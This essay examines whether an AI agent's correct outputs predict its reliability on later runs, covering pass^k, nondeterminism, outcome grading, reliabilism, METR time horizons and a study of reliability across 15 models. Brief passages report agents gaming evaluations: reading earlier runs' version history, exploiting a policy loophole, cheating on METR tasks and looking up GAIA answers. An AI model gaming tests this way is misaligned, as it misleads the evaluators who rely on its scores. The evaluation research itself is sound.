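# Whether an AI agent's correct outputs predict its reliability on future runs

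## What a successful run shows and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools to take actions, such as searching a database, running code or issuing a refund. Developers test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. But a language model can respond differently to the same request, so an agent that completes a task today may fail at it tomorrow. Anyone who plans to rely on an agent needs to know how well a correct result predicts success on future runs.

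Suppose an airline customer asks an agent to change a flight on a basic economy ticket. The airline forbids such changes, so the agent has to decline, offer to cancel the booking and make a new one, and do that if the customer agrees. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on cases like this, with a second language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the airline's database is in the correct final state and that the agent told the customer everything they needed to know. If both checks pass, the agent has handled the case correctly once, and the airline would like to know what that implies about its future runs.

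A *task* consists of the starting database, the customer's instruction and the criteria for success. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task (papers also say trial, attempt or sample), and its *log* is the record of the steps, tool calls, tool responses and any visible reasoning. The *grader* marks the run as a success or a failure. It is a program in this example, but it can also be a person or another model. If an agent ends a run by announcing a booking, the result that counts is whether the database holds a reservation, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Even a database check can miss some failures. Yao and colleagues concede that their grader could pass an agent that processed a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

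Here, *agent* means one fixed configuration. Changing the model, the instructions or the tools produces a different agent, which needs its own track record.

An agent's *success probability* on a task is the share of runs it would complete if it ran the task indefinitely under fixed conditions. Nobody observes this share directly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that it depends on the agent, the task and the grader together, so a task has no success probability of its own. The *task population* is the set of tasks about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, weighted by how often they arise. For the airline, that might be every request its customers send in a year.

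*Capability* means that the agent can complete a task in at least some runs. *Reliability* means how dependably it completes tasks, and avoids harm, across runs and stated conditions. The successful rebooking is direct evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of reliability.

### Three ways to count successes

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with three measures. *Pass@1* is the average share of single runs that succeed. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do. If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, then

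pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. The two are equal for a single run but soon differ widely. If each run has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is about 98% and pass^3 is about 42%. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where a developer can make several attempts and use tests to pick one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as airline customer service, where an agent can't serve the same customer several times and keep the best attempt.

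The evaluator computes pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, for each task and then averages the results. Averaging the success rates first can give the wrong answer. In a toy example from Milletarì and Kundu, three quarters of requests are for a task the agent completes 20% of the time, and the rest are for a task it completes 80% of the time. Its average success rate, pass@1, is 35%. Squaring that figure gives a 12% chance of two successes in a row, but the correct pass^2 is 19%, because most of the repeated successes come from the easier task.

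If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, cubing its observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.51 as an estimate of pass^3, the probability that three runs all succeed. This method overstates consistency on average because it can count the same run more than once, as if each repeat were a new run. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of three different runs that contain only successes, which is 56 out of 120, or 0.47.

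The gap between the measures can be wide. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from GitHub and graded by automated tests. One agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Someone who saw only its best attempts would think it could handle more than half of the problems, which is true only if it gets five attempts at each.

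### Why identical runs differ

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that spreads the probability out when it is high and concentrates it on the top-scoring token when it is low. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a support agent with four possible next tokens, each of which begins a different action. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks a clarifying question 14% and denies the request 2%. So in more than a third of runs, the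 agent starts with an action other than the most likely one.

Sampling a different token might change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but in an agent the difference carries into later steps. The sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, and a changed action brings back a different tool response, which affects everything afterwards. Bjarnason and colleagues compared the logs of repeated runs token by token and found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their length, then followed different solution strategies.

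Setting the temperature to zero makes the software pick the top-scoring token every time (*greedy decoding*), which removes the random draw but does not ensure that the agent repeats itself. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes, for language models, the explanation engineers often give, which is that a graphics processor's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. It cites a test in which a processor repeated the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and returned bit-for-bit identical results.

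The AI company traces the main cause to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the result. When two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, that small change can reverse their order, and the run then continues from a different token. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), greedy decoding gave different outputs across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers reduced the variation in the top token's probability to nearly zero.

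Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times on the same 500 problems at temperature zero, and it solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them per run. Results on individual problems must have changed more often than those totals suggest, since a problem gained in one run offsets a problem lost. Setting the temperature to zero can also lower an agent's success rate. Another of their agents solved 31.4% of problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero, though a third did about equally well at both settings.

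The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. In *τ-bench* the database tools are deterministic, but the simulated customer is a sampled language model and may phrase the same request differently in each run. Real deployments add live web pages, databases that other people are editing, clocks, and services that time out. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a web page from changing. If an evaluator fixes everything by replaying the same seed, tool responses and numerical conditions, the agent will repeat its success exactly. This is useful for finding bugs, but it adds no evidence about reliability because it repeats the same random draw.

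### Four conclusions one might draw

The airline could take the successful rebooking as evidence for any of four claims, but each depends on an assumption that the run alone cannot establish.

The narrowest claim is that the agent will complete *the same task again*. This requires later runs to take place under the same conditions as the first, and runs not to influence one another. The same configuration must be running, which a customer of a hosted model cannot always check, and the environment must start clean. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the version history left by earlier runs. An agent that can read an earlier run's answer will look very consistent. Even under ideal conditions, the claim depends on a high probability of success, and [measuring how often a success repeats takes many runs].

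The next case is *the same task slightly changed*, such as when the customer says "switch" instead of "change", or the database returns its columns in another order. Here the airline must assume that the agent's success did not depend on such details, which can easily be false for a particular agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with reworded instructions that kept the meaning, and found that sensitivity to the rewording varied substantially between models. Most of the same models coped well with deliberately broken tools, so robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another.

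A claim about *other tasks from the population* needs an assumption about how the evaluator chose the task. A task drawn at random from the airline's real requests gives some evidence about the average request, but one picked because it made a clean demonstration may give none. Milletarì and Kundu show that more runs can measure an agent's success rate on a fixed set of tasks as precisely as one likes without reducing the uncertainty about unseen tasks, and no number of runs will correct an unrepresentative set.

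The airline cares most about *use later on*, the claim that rests on the most untested assumptions. The earlier assumptions must hold now and keep holding as customers change their habits, the airline rewrites its policy and the model's provider ships updates. Rabanser and colleagues describe migrated databases and altered tool formats as ordinary conditions of deployment. The consequences of failure must also be tolerable, and a success rate does not measure them. An agent that fails by asking for help can have the same score as one that fails by cancelling the wrong ticket.

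### How much one success proves

Suppose the grader is right, the task was fixed in advance, and the evaluator made exactly one attempt. Even in this best case, the successful rebooking shows only that the agent's probability of completing this task is above zero and, with 95% confidence, at least 5%. If the true probability were 5%, a single run would succeed one time in twenty, so an evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of error can rule out only values below 5%.

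That lower bound is very low for an airline. The single run also does little to distinguish between the success rates above it. An agent that never fails is twice as likely to produce a success as one that fails half the time, but an agent that succeeds 99% of the time is only 1.1 times as likely to produce one as an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, even though the second would mishandle ten times as many bookings. Someone who already knows that the agent does well on similar requests may reasonably expect a higher success rate, but the evidence for that comes from the other runs.

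The same floor applies to the average over the whole task population if the evaluator drew the task at random from that population. Without a random draw, the population average has no floor.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If the developer made ten attempts and showed the airline one that worked, the demonstration shows only that at least one of ten runs succeeded, and the floor drops from 5% to about 0.5%. Published demonstrations seldom include the number of attempts. An unbroken series of successes raises the floor, but never to 100%. Milletarì and Kundu note that the usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every run has passed, which is a flaw in the formula, since the agent may still fail.

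Evaluators hold three broad views on how correct outputs can justify expectations about later runs. The first is that outputs are the right thing to judge, given sound graders and enough runs. Anthropic's guide leans this way, advising teams to favor grading what an agent produced over grading the path it took. Rabanser and colleagues hold the second view, that reliability is distinct from average accuracy and evaluators have to measure it separately, with repeated runs and altered conditions. The third view is that evaluators should also examine the log, because a run can reach the right result by a process that is unlikely to work again.

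## The case for judging agents by their outputs

An airline customer who wants to change flights cares whether she gets the right ticket at the right price, not in what order the agent looked up the fare rules. Much the same is true of the airline, and of a company that uses an agent to write code. The simplest way to evaluate an agent is therefore to look at what it delivered.

Grading an agent's steps as well as its output can make a test worse. Most tasks have several good solutions, and the person who writes the test has usually thought of one or two. Anthropic says engineers are often tempted to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order, and that the resulting tests are brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. The company therefore usually recommends grading the result instead.

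Anthropic's guide mentions a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found and used a loophole in the airline's policy. The agent failed the test as written, but Anthropic judges that it found a better solution for the user.

The example supports the outcome view less than it seems to. If τ²-bench grades as its predecessor does, by checking the final state of a database, then the agent failed a check on its result. Grading outcomes gives credit for an unforeseen method only if the grader also accepts an unforeseen result. Calling the result "better for the user" also leaves out the airline, which wrote the policy and might want the loophole closed. Somebody has to decide whose criteria count before anyone can grade the result.

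Faulty outcome graders can badly distort scores. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random results nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after those faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive software around it. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the logs. So even people who judge agents by their outputs have a reason to read logs, which is to check the grader.

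### Side effects

A correct result can hide damage done along the way. An agent might fix one bug but introduce another, or issue the right refund but cancel an unrelated booking.

Defenders of outcome grading can reply that a grader can check the final state for such damage. SWE-Bench-Verified passes a fix only if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work, inspects files, application settings and databases after the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on outcomes alone. Its examples include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, but a grader could also catch those errors by comparing the payment records with the correct ones.

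The reply fails when the harm leaves no trace in the state the grader inspects. Suppose a support agent sends a refund without checking who is asking, and the person happens to be the real customer. The database looks the same as it would if the agent had checked. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a refund agent covers this by requiring a call to an identity-verification tool, in addition to checking that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. This constrains one step of the agent's path and leaves the rest open. An evaluator can add a similar check for any step the business requires regardless of the outcome, but only if someone has thought of that step.

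### Why count results directly

Outcome grading also has a statistical argument behind it. What the airline wants to know is the agent's success probability p. If an evaluator makes n independent runs and c of them succeed, then c/n is an unbiased estimate of p, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p at 0.8 and 100 runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points. The calculation needs no assumption about how the agent works.

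Process evidence bears on p only indirectly. Suppose a reviewer reads the logs and sorts the runs into sound and unsound ones. Then

p = P(sound) × P(success | sound) + P(unsound) × P(success | unsound).

If 70% of runs are sound, and sound runs succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, the overall success rate p is 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. The reviewer can get the 70% from the logs but needs graded outcomes to get the 90% and the 60%. If every run has been graded, the reviewer can estimate p by counting the successes. Sorting the logs into sound and unsound runs improves that estimate only if the reviewer already knows something about how soundness relates to success, or has many logs whose outcomes are slow or expensive to check.

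Reading logs also costs money that could pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues raise this objection and answer that reading a few logs closely yields more information than additional runs. The better choice depends on what might be wrong with the evaluation. Quadrupling the number of runs will halve the standard error, but it won't fix a grader that checks the wrong thing.

Kirgis and colleagues also object to the principle that "a win is a win". They argue that an evaluation is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use, so it matters whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the software or the environment. An evaluator who judges only outcomes can test this by making such changes, running the agent again and counting its successes. That can take a great many runs, and it covers only the changes the evaluator thinks to try.

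### Reliability without transparency

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *process reliabilism*, which dates from 1979, holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, even if nobody can explain how the process works. Someone who sees a cup in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about optics, but someone who merely guesses correctly that it is there is not. On this view, justification depends on how often a source is right, so a single correct output justifies nothing by itself.

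Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this to algorithms under the name *computational reliabilism*. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, which means that it produces true outputs most of the time. The rival position is that justification requires transparency, so someone must show how the algorithm's internal steps led to the output. Durán thinks this is often impossible, because people cannot survey everything that contributed to the result.

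The theory applies to agents only if "true output" means "successful run". Even then, "most of the time" is a weak standard for an airline, because an agent that mishandled four bookings in ten would meet it.

Durán argues that a good track record is not enough to justify believing an algorithm's outputs. He treats reliability as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, and past results are only evidence of that. His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from ID photos. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing its classifications, because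 nothing known about crime supports inferring criminality from a face.

He argues that *reliability indicators* have to supply what a track record lacks. Some are technical, such as validation against independent data and the past success of similar methods. Others are whether experts built established knowledge of the subject into the algorithm, and whether other researchers have tested, replicated and debated its results. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software gave patients overdoses, shows why these indicators matter. Its developers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and the machine had no backup safeguard. A hospital could have seen a long run of correct treatments and still had good reason not to trust the machine.

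In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take the same approach to people working with AI systems. They treat past performance as one indicator among several, partly because it summarises cases whose answers are already known and may not hold after an update. Neither work gives a formula for weighing the indicators, and Durán admits that they can conflict. An airline therefore can't use this theory to calculate how reliable an agent is when it has an excellent record but a careless testing history. The theory does support trusting an agent without understanding its internal workings, but not because of its outputs alone.

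### Which success rate applies?

Reliabilism faces the *generality problem*. A success rate describes a type of process, but any one run belongs to many types, and the agent may have a different success rate on each. The rebooking, for example, is a customer-service request, a request about a basic economy ticket, and a basic economy request from a customer who accepts the first offer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By type of work, their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If launching a particular training run would take a person three hours, both the 46% and the 35% apply. Neither figure is wrong, and more runs would make both more precise without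 settling which one to use.

The narrowest type contains only the run itself, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%. A very broad type has a stable average that may not fit any particular case. One of Durán's examples of an algorithm that may be reliable only locally is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. "Recommending cancer treatments" was too broad a type, because Watson had succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

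The decision at hand can often determine which success rate to use. An airline that plans to give the agent every request needs the agent's average success rate across all requests. If it can send basic economy cases to human staff, it needs a separate rate for those. But someone still has to judge which cases are similar enough to count together, because the success counts alone don't determine that.

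### Does enough capability bring reliability?

The most ambitious argument for the outcome view is that a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. As p, the probability of success on a single run, approaches 1, so do pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. The chance of at least one failure in k runs is at most k(1 − p), which approaches 0 as p approaches 1.

| Success probability (p) | pass@10 | pass^10 | pass^100 |
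|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 0% |
| 90% | about 100% | 34.9% | 0.003% |
| 99% | about 100% | 90.4% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | about 100% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The mathematics is right, but p, the chance that a run succeeds, has to be very close to 1. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding ten times in a row. p has to be even closer to 1 when more runs must succeed, and an airline may handle thousands of requests a day.

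Progress on hard tasks may also make agents more reliable on easy ones. If a task has 100 equally difficult steps and any error causes failure, an agent needs a success rate of 99.3% per step to complete the task half the time. The same agent would complete a task with ten such steps 93% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research group METR, concludes that models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

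METR's figures allow a rough test. The group estimates how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, runs each agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating success to task length. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its *80% time horizon* is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) |
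|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min (original tasks); 5 h 20 min (revised tasks) | 16 h or more (revised tasks) |
| 80% horizon | 27 min (original tasks) | about 4 h (revised tasks) |

The figures come from different editions of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the 27-minute figure, which METR measured on its original suite of 170 tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the suite to 228 tasks, and Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose by 11%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam read the four-hour figure for Mythos Preview off METR's chart.

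The 16 hours is best treated as a minimum. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 tasks in the revised suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. In a February progress report, METR (2026) had already called the suite nearly saturated. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an intermediate model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The results also depend on how METR scores runs in which an agent cheats.

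Even so, both horizons clearly grew. Opus 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing a 27-minute task. If success follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, and Mythos Preview's 80% and 50% horizons are 4 and 16 hours, its chance of completing a task of that length is about 97%. If its 50% horizon is instead 43 hours, which would keep the ratio between the two horizons the same as for Opus 4.5, the chance is about 93%. Reliability on tasks of a fixed length therefore seems to rise with capability. But people tend to give better agents longer tasks, and every agent, by definition, fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon.

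Those failures need not be spread evenly across tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaged over those tasks, its chance of succeeding six times in a row on the same task was therefore at least a third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, that figure would have been under 2%.

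METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. His objection is fair, because the 99% horizon could follow a similar trend and still be much shorter. On the two curves assumed above, Mythos Preview's 99% horizon would be between one and ten minutes. Rabanser and colleagues also think reliability still needs to be measured separately when accuracy rises.

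More recent figures from real work also show improvement, but the success rates are much lower. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Unlike METR's tasks, much of the work inside a company is neither self-contained nor gradable by a program. At these success rates, pass@k and pass^k still differ greatly.

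## The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Two airline agents that each complete 60% of their tasks can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of completing any task on each run. The airline can learn which requests the consistent agent gets wrong and send them to human staff, but it can't do that with the erratic one. If the consistent agent completes a task once, it will complete that task every time, whereas the erratic agent will complete it again only 60% of the time.

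Rabanser and colleagues argue from such cases that evaluators should measure reliability separately from *accuracy*, their word for pass@1. Agents with the same accuracy can also differ in how well they handle reworded requests, whether their stated confidence helps predict mistakes, and how much damage those mistakes do. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) similarly separates consistency, robustness and fault tolerance.

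### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, railways and industrial processes, and found four concerns that recur under different names.

*Consistency* is whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Aviation regulators require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. *Robustness* is whether a system still performs well when conditions change, which is why the same regulators require tests of sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. *Predictability* is whether people can tell when a system is likely to fail. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could go wrong and estimate how probable they are. *Safety* concerns the damage a failure does, and the limits are strictest for the worst failures. Aviation, for example, aims for fewer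 than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Engineers in these fields define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. Calculating it requires an agreed definition of failure, a known pattern of demands and a bounded set of operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that none of these exists yet for agents, so they call their scores a "working operationalization", meaning measures that people can use now while the theory is still being developed. A reliability score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that an agent has an 85% chance of succeeding on its next run.

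### Scoring consistency

*Outcome consistency* is the score that bears most directly on whether a success will repeat. The evaluator runs a task K times, finds the share of successes p̂, and computes

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1. With four successes it scores 0.36, and with three it scores 0.04. The formula treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. The evaluator averages the scores over all tasks.

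Because consistent failure counts as consistency, the score has to be read together with accuracy. The two combined do show how well one success predicts another. If a is the agent's accuracy and C is its true outcome consistency, then the chance that an agent that has completed a task will complete it again is

1 − (1 − C)/(4a).

This follows from pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, which equals a − (1 − C)/4. Dividing pass^2 by a gives the chance of a second success after a first. The airline's two agents have C values of 1 and 0.04, so their chances of a second success after a first are 100% and 60%.

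With few runs, the measured score tends to be too high. If the true success probability on a task is p, the measured score exceeds the true one on average by

4p(1 − p)/K.

An agent with a 50% chance of success has a true consistency of 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average, because four or five results sometimes match by luck. Over three runs, it averages 0.33.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's website, defends the formula as a description of the observed runs, not an estimate for a wider population. But anyone asking about future runs wants that estimate. Multiplying the score's shortfall from 1 by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs, makes the correction, so a score of 0.8 from five runs becomes 0.75.

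Two other scores compare the logs of repeated runs. One measures whether the agent takes the same types of action in similar proportions, and the other whether it takes them in the same order. A further score measures how much runs vary in cost and duration. Low scores on these measures matter to an airline that has to audit the agent's work or budget for it, even when every run succeeds.

### Scoring robustness, predictability and safety

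To measure robustness, the evaluator divides accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The ratio compares averages, so an agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail at five tasks and succeed at five others.

To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100. *Calibration* is how closely these figures match the agent's actual success rate. *Discrimination* is the probability that the agent gives a randomly chosen success a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time has perfect calibration, but its confidence gives no help in finding the mistakes. The *Brier score* combines the two qualities. For confidence c and outcome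 y, where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

1 − average of (c − y)².

Rabanser and colleagues chose the simple question because most customers of commercial models can't use more sophisticated methods, such as reading the model's internal probabilities. But the agent answers only after it has finished, so its answer can help staff choose which cases to review, though it can't stop a mistaken refund.

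To measure safety, a language model (GPT-4o) checks the log for breaches of specific rules, such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without authorisation. *Compliance* is the share of runs with no breach. *Harm severity* covers only the runs with a breach. Each of these runs is weighted by its worst breach, at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is 1 minus the average weight, so a higher score means less severe harm.

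Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The average excludes safety because good scores elsewhere could hide rare but severe harm. In the project's published scores, outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score and so only a ninth of overall reliability. The predictability score comes from the Brier score alone.

### The experiment

The final paper, which appeared at ICML 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps, and its grader checks for an exact match with the right answer. The other benchmark consists of 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, those left after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

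The researchers planned to run each task five times. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In another test, they changed the format of tools and their responses, for example by renaming data fields or switching from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. They set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it.

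The fault test was milder than its 20% failure rate suggests. The software simulated a failure, such as a timeout or server error, in 20% of tool calls, but it tried to recover up to three times before passing an error to the agent. These attempts worked with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three failed only 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The agent therefore had to deal with an error in about 2% of calls.

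### What the tests found

The scores below come from the tracker, specifically its page *Benchmark* for GAIA and its pages *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* for *τ-bench*.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
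| τ-bench accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku has a high outcome consistency on GAIA, 0.84, because it fails most of the questions on every run. The most accurate agent, which answers 79.2% of questions correctly, has the same score. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to take similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

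The *τ-bench* consistency scores rest on very little data. The paper specifies five runs per task, but the published figures for these three agents match three runs per task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 62 of 78 runs, and its consistency score implies that 21 of the 26 tasks had the same result every time, compared with 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that either agent is more consistent.

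But the two models differed greatly in how often they repeated a success. After correction for the small number of runs, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 92% chance of completing a task again after succeeding at it, compared with 56% for Claude 3 Haiku. These are rough estimates, and Haiku's is based on only 16 successful runs, but they are still more useful for answering the airline's question than the two consistency scores, which are nearly the same.

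Robustness provides the clearest evidence that equally accurate agents can differ in reliability. GPT-5.2 and another agent both answered about a third of the GAIA questions correctly, and both had an outcome consistency of 0.58. The other agent lost no accuracy when the researchers reworded the questions or introduced faults. GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its usual accuracy with rewording and 38% with faults (scores of 0.73 and 0.62). The rewording result is more convincing, because errors occurred in only about 2% of calls, which makes the 38% drop hard to attribute to the faults alone.

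Most other agents scored close to 1 on the fault test, but it was too mild to show whether they would cope with a bad outage. Scores for handling rewording on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1. Rewording had little effect on most of the leading models on *τ-bench*, possibly because the airline's tools allow fewer ways to act on a misreading. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search.

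Newer models are better calibrated, but their discrimination, or how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is not always better. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the worst discrimination of all 15, at 0.57. If an airline used an agent like that and had staff review only its least confident answers, they would catch few more errors than by picking answers at random. On *τ-bench*, discrimination was 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

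Safety improved the most. The published compliance scores on *τ-bench* imply that GPT-4o, as the judge, found a breach in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs, 4 of GPT-5.2's and 5 of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across all models. The severity scores for the newer agents average only four or five cases each, too few to rank the agents. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a language model judge has reliability problems of its own.

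### Differences from the preprint

The February 2026 preprint reported lower consistency than the final results, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency across 14 models. The final results, averaged over both benchmarks, range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Most of that change comes from an error in the original formula, which gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs got no more credit than one that succeeded in three. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, a page from the preprint period, lists an outcome consistency of 0.538, which is 14 out of 26, the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers reported the mistake. They also closed loopholes that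 had let agents look up the GAIA answers, and added newer models.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The study's main claim is that accuracy improved rapidly over two years but reliability improved only slightly. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while overall reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

Those numbers exaggerate the gap, because the weakest agent already scored 0.69 on reliability and had little room to improve. GPT-5.5 closed about 65% of the distance between Haiku's accuracy and a perfect score, and about half of the corresponding distance in reliability. By this measure, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is much smaller.

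Overall reliability is strongly correlated with accuracy. The correlation is about 0.92 across the 15 agents in the tracker's final table, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this comes from predictability, which has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, compared with 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

An agent's Brier score can improve without its confidence becoming any more informative. If an agent claims to be 90% confident in everything, it gets a better score simply by succeeding more often. At the *τ-bench* accuracies of Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, such an agent would score 0.35, 0.67 and 0.83. The three real agents scored only slightly higher, at 0.38, 0.69 and 0.84.

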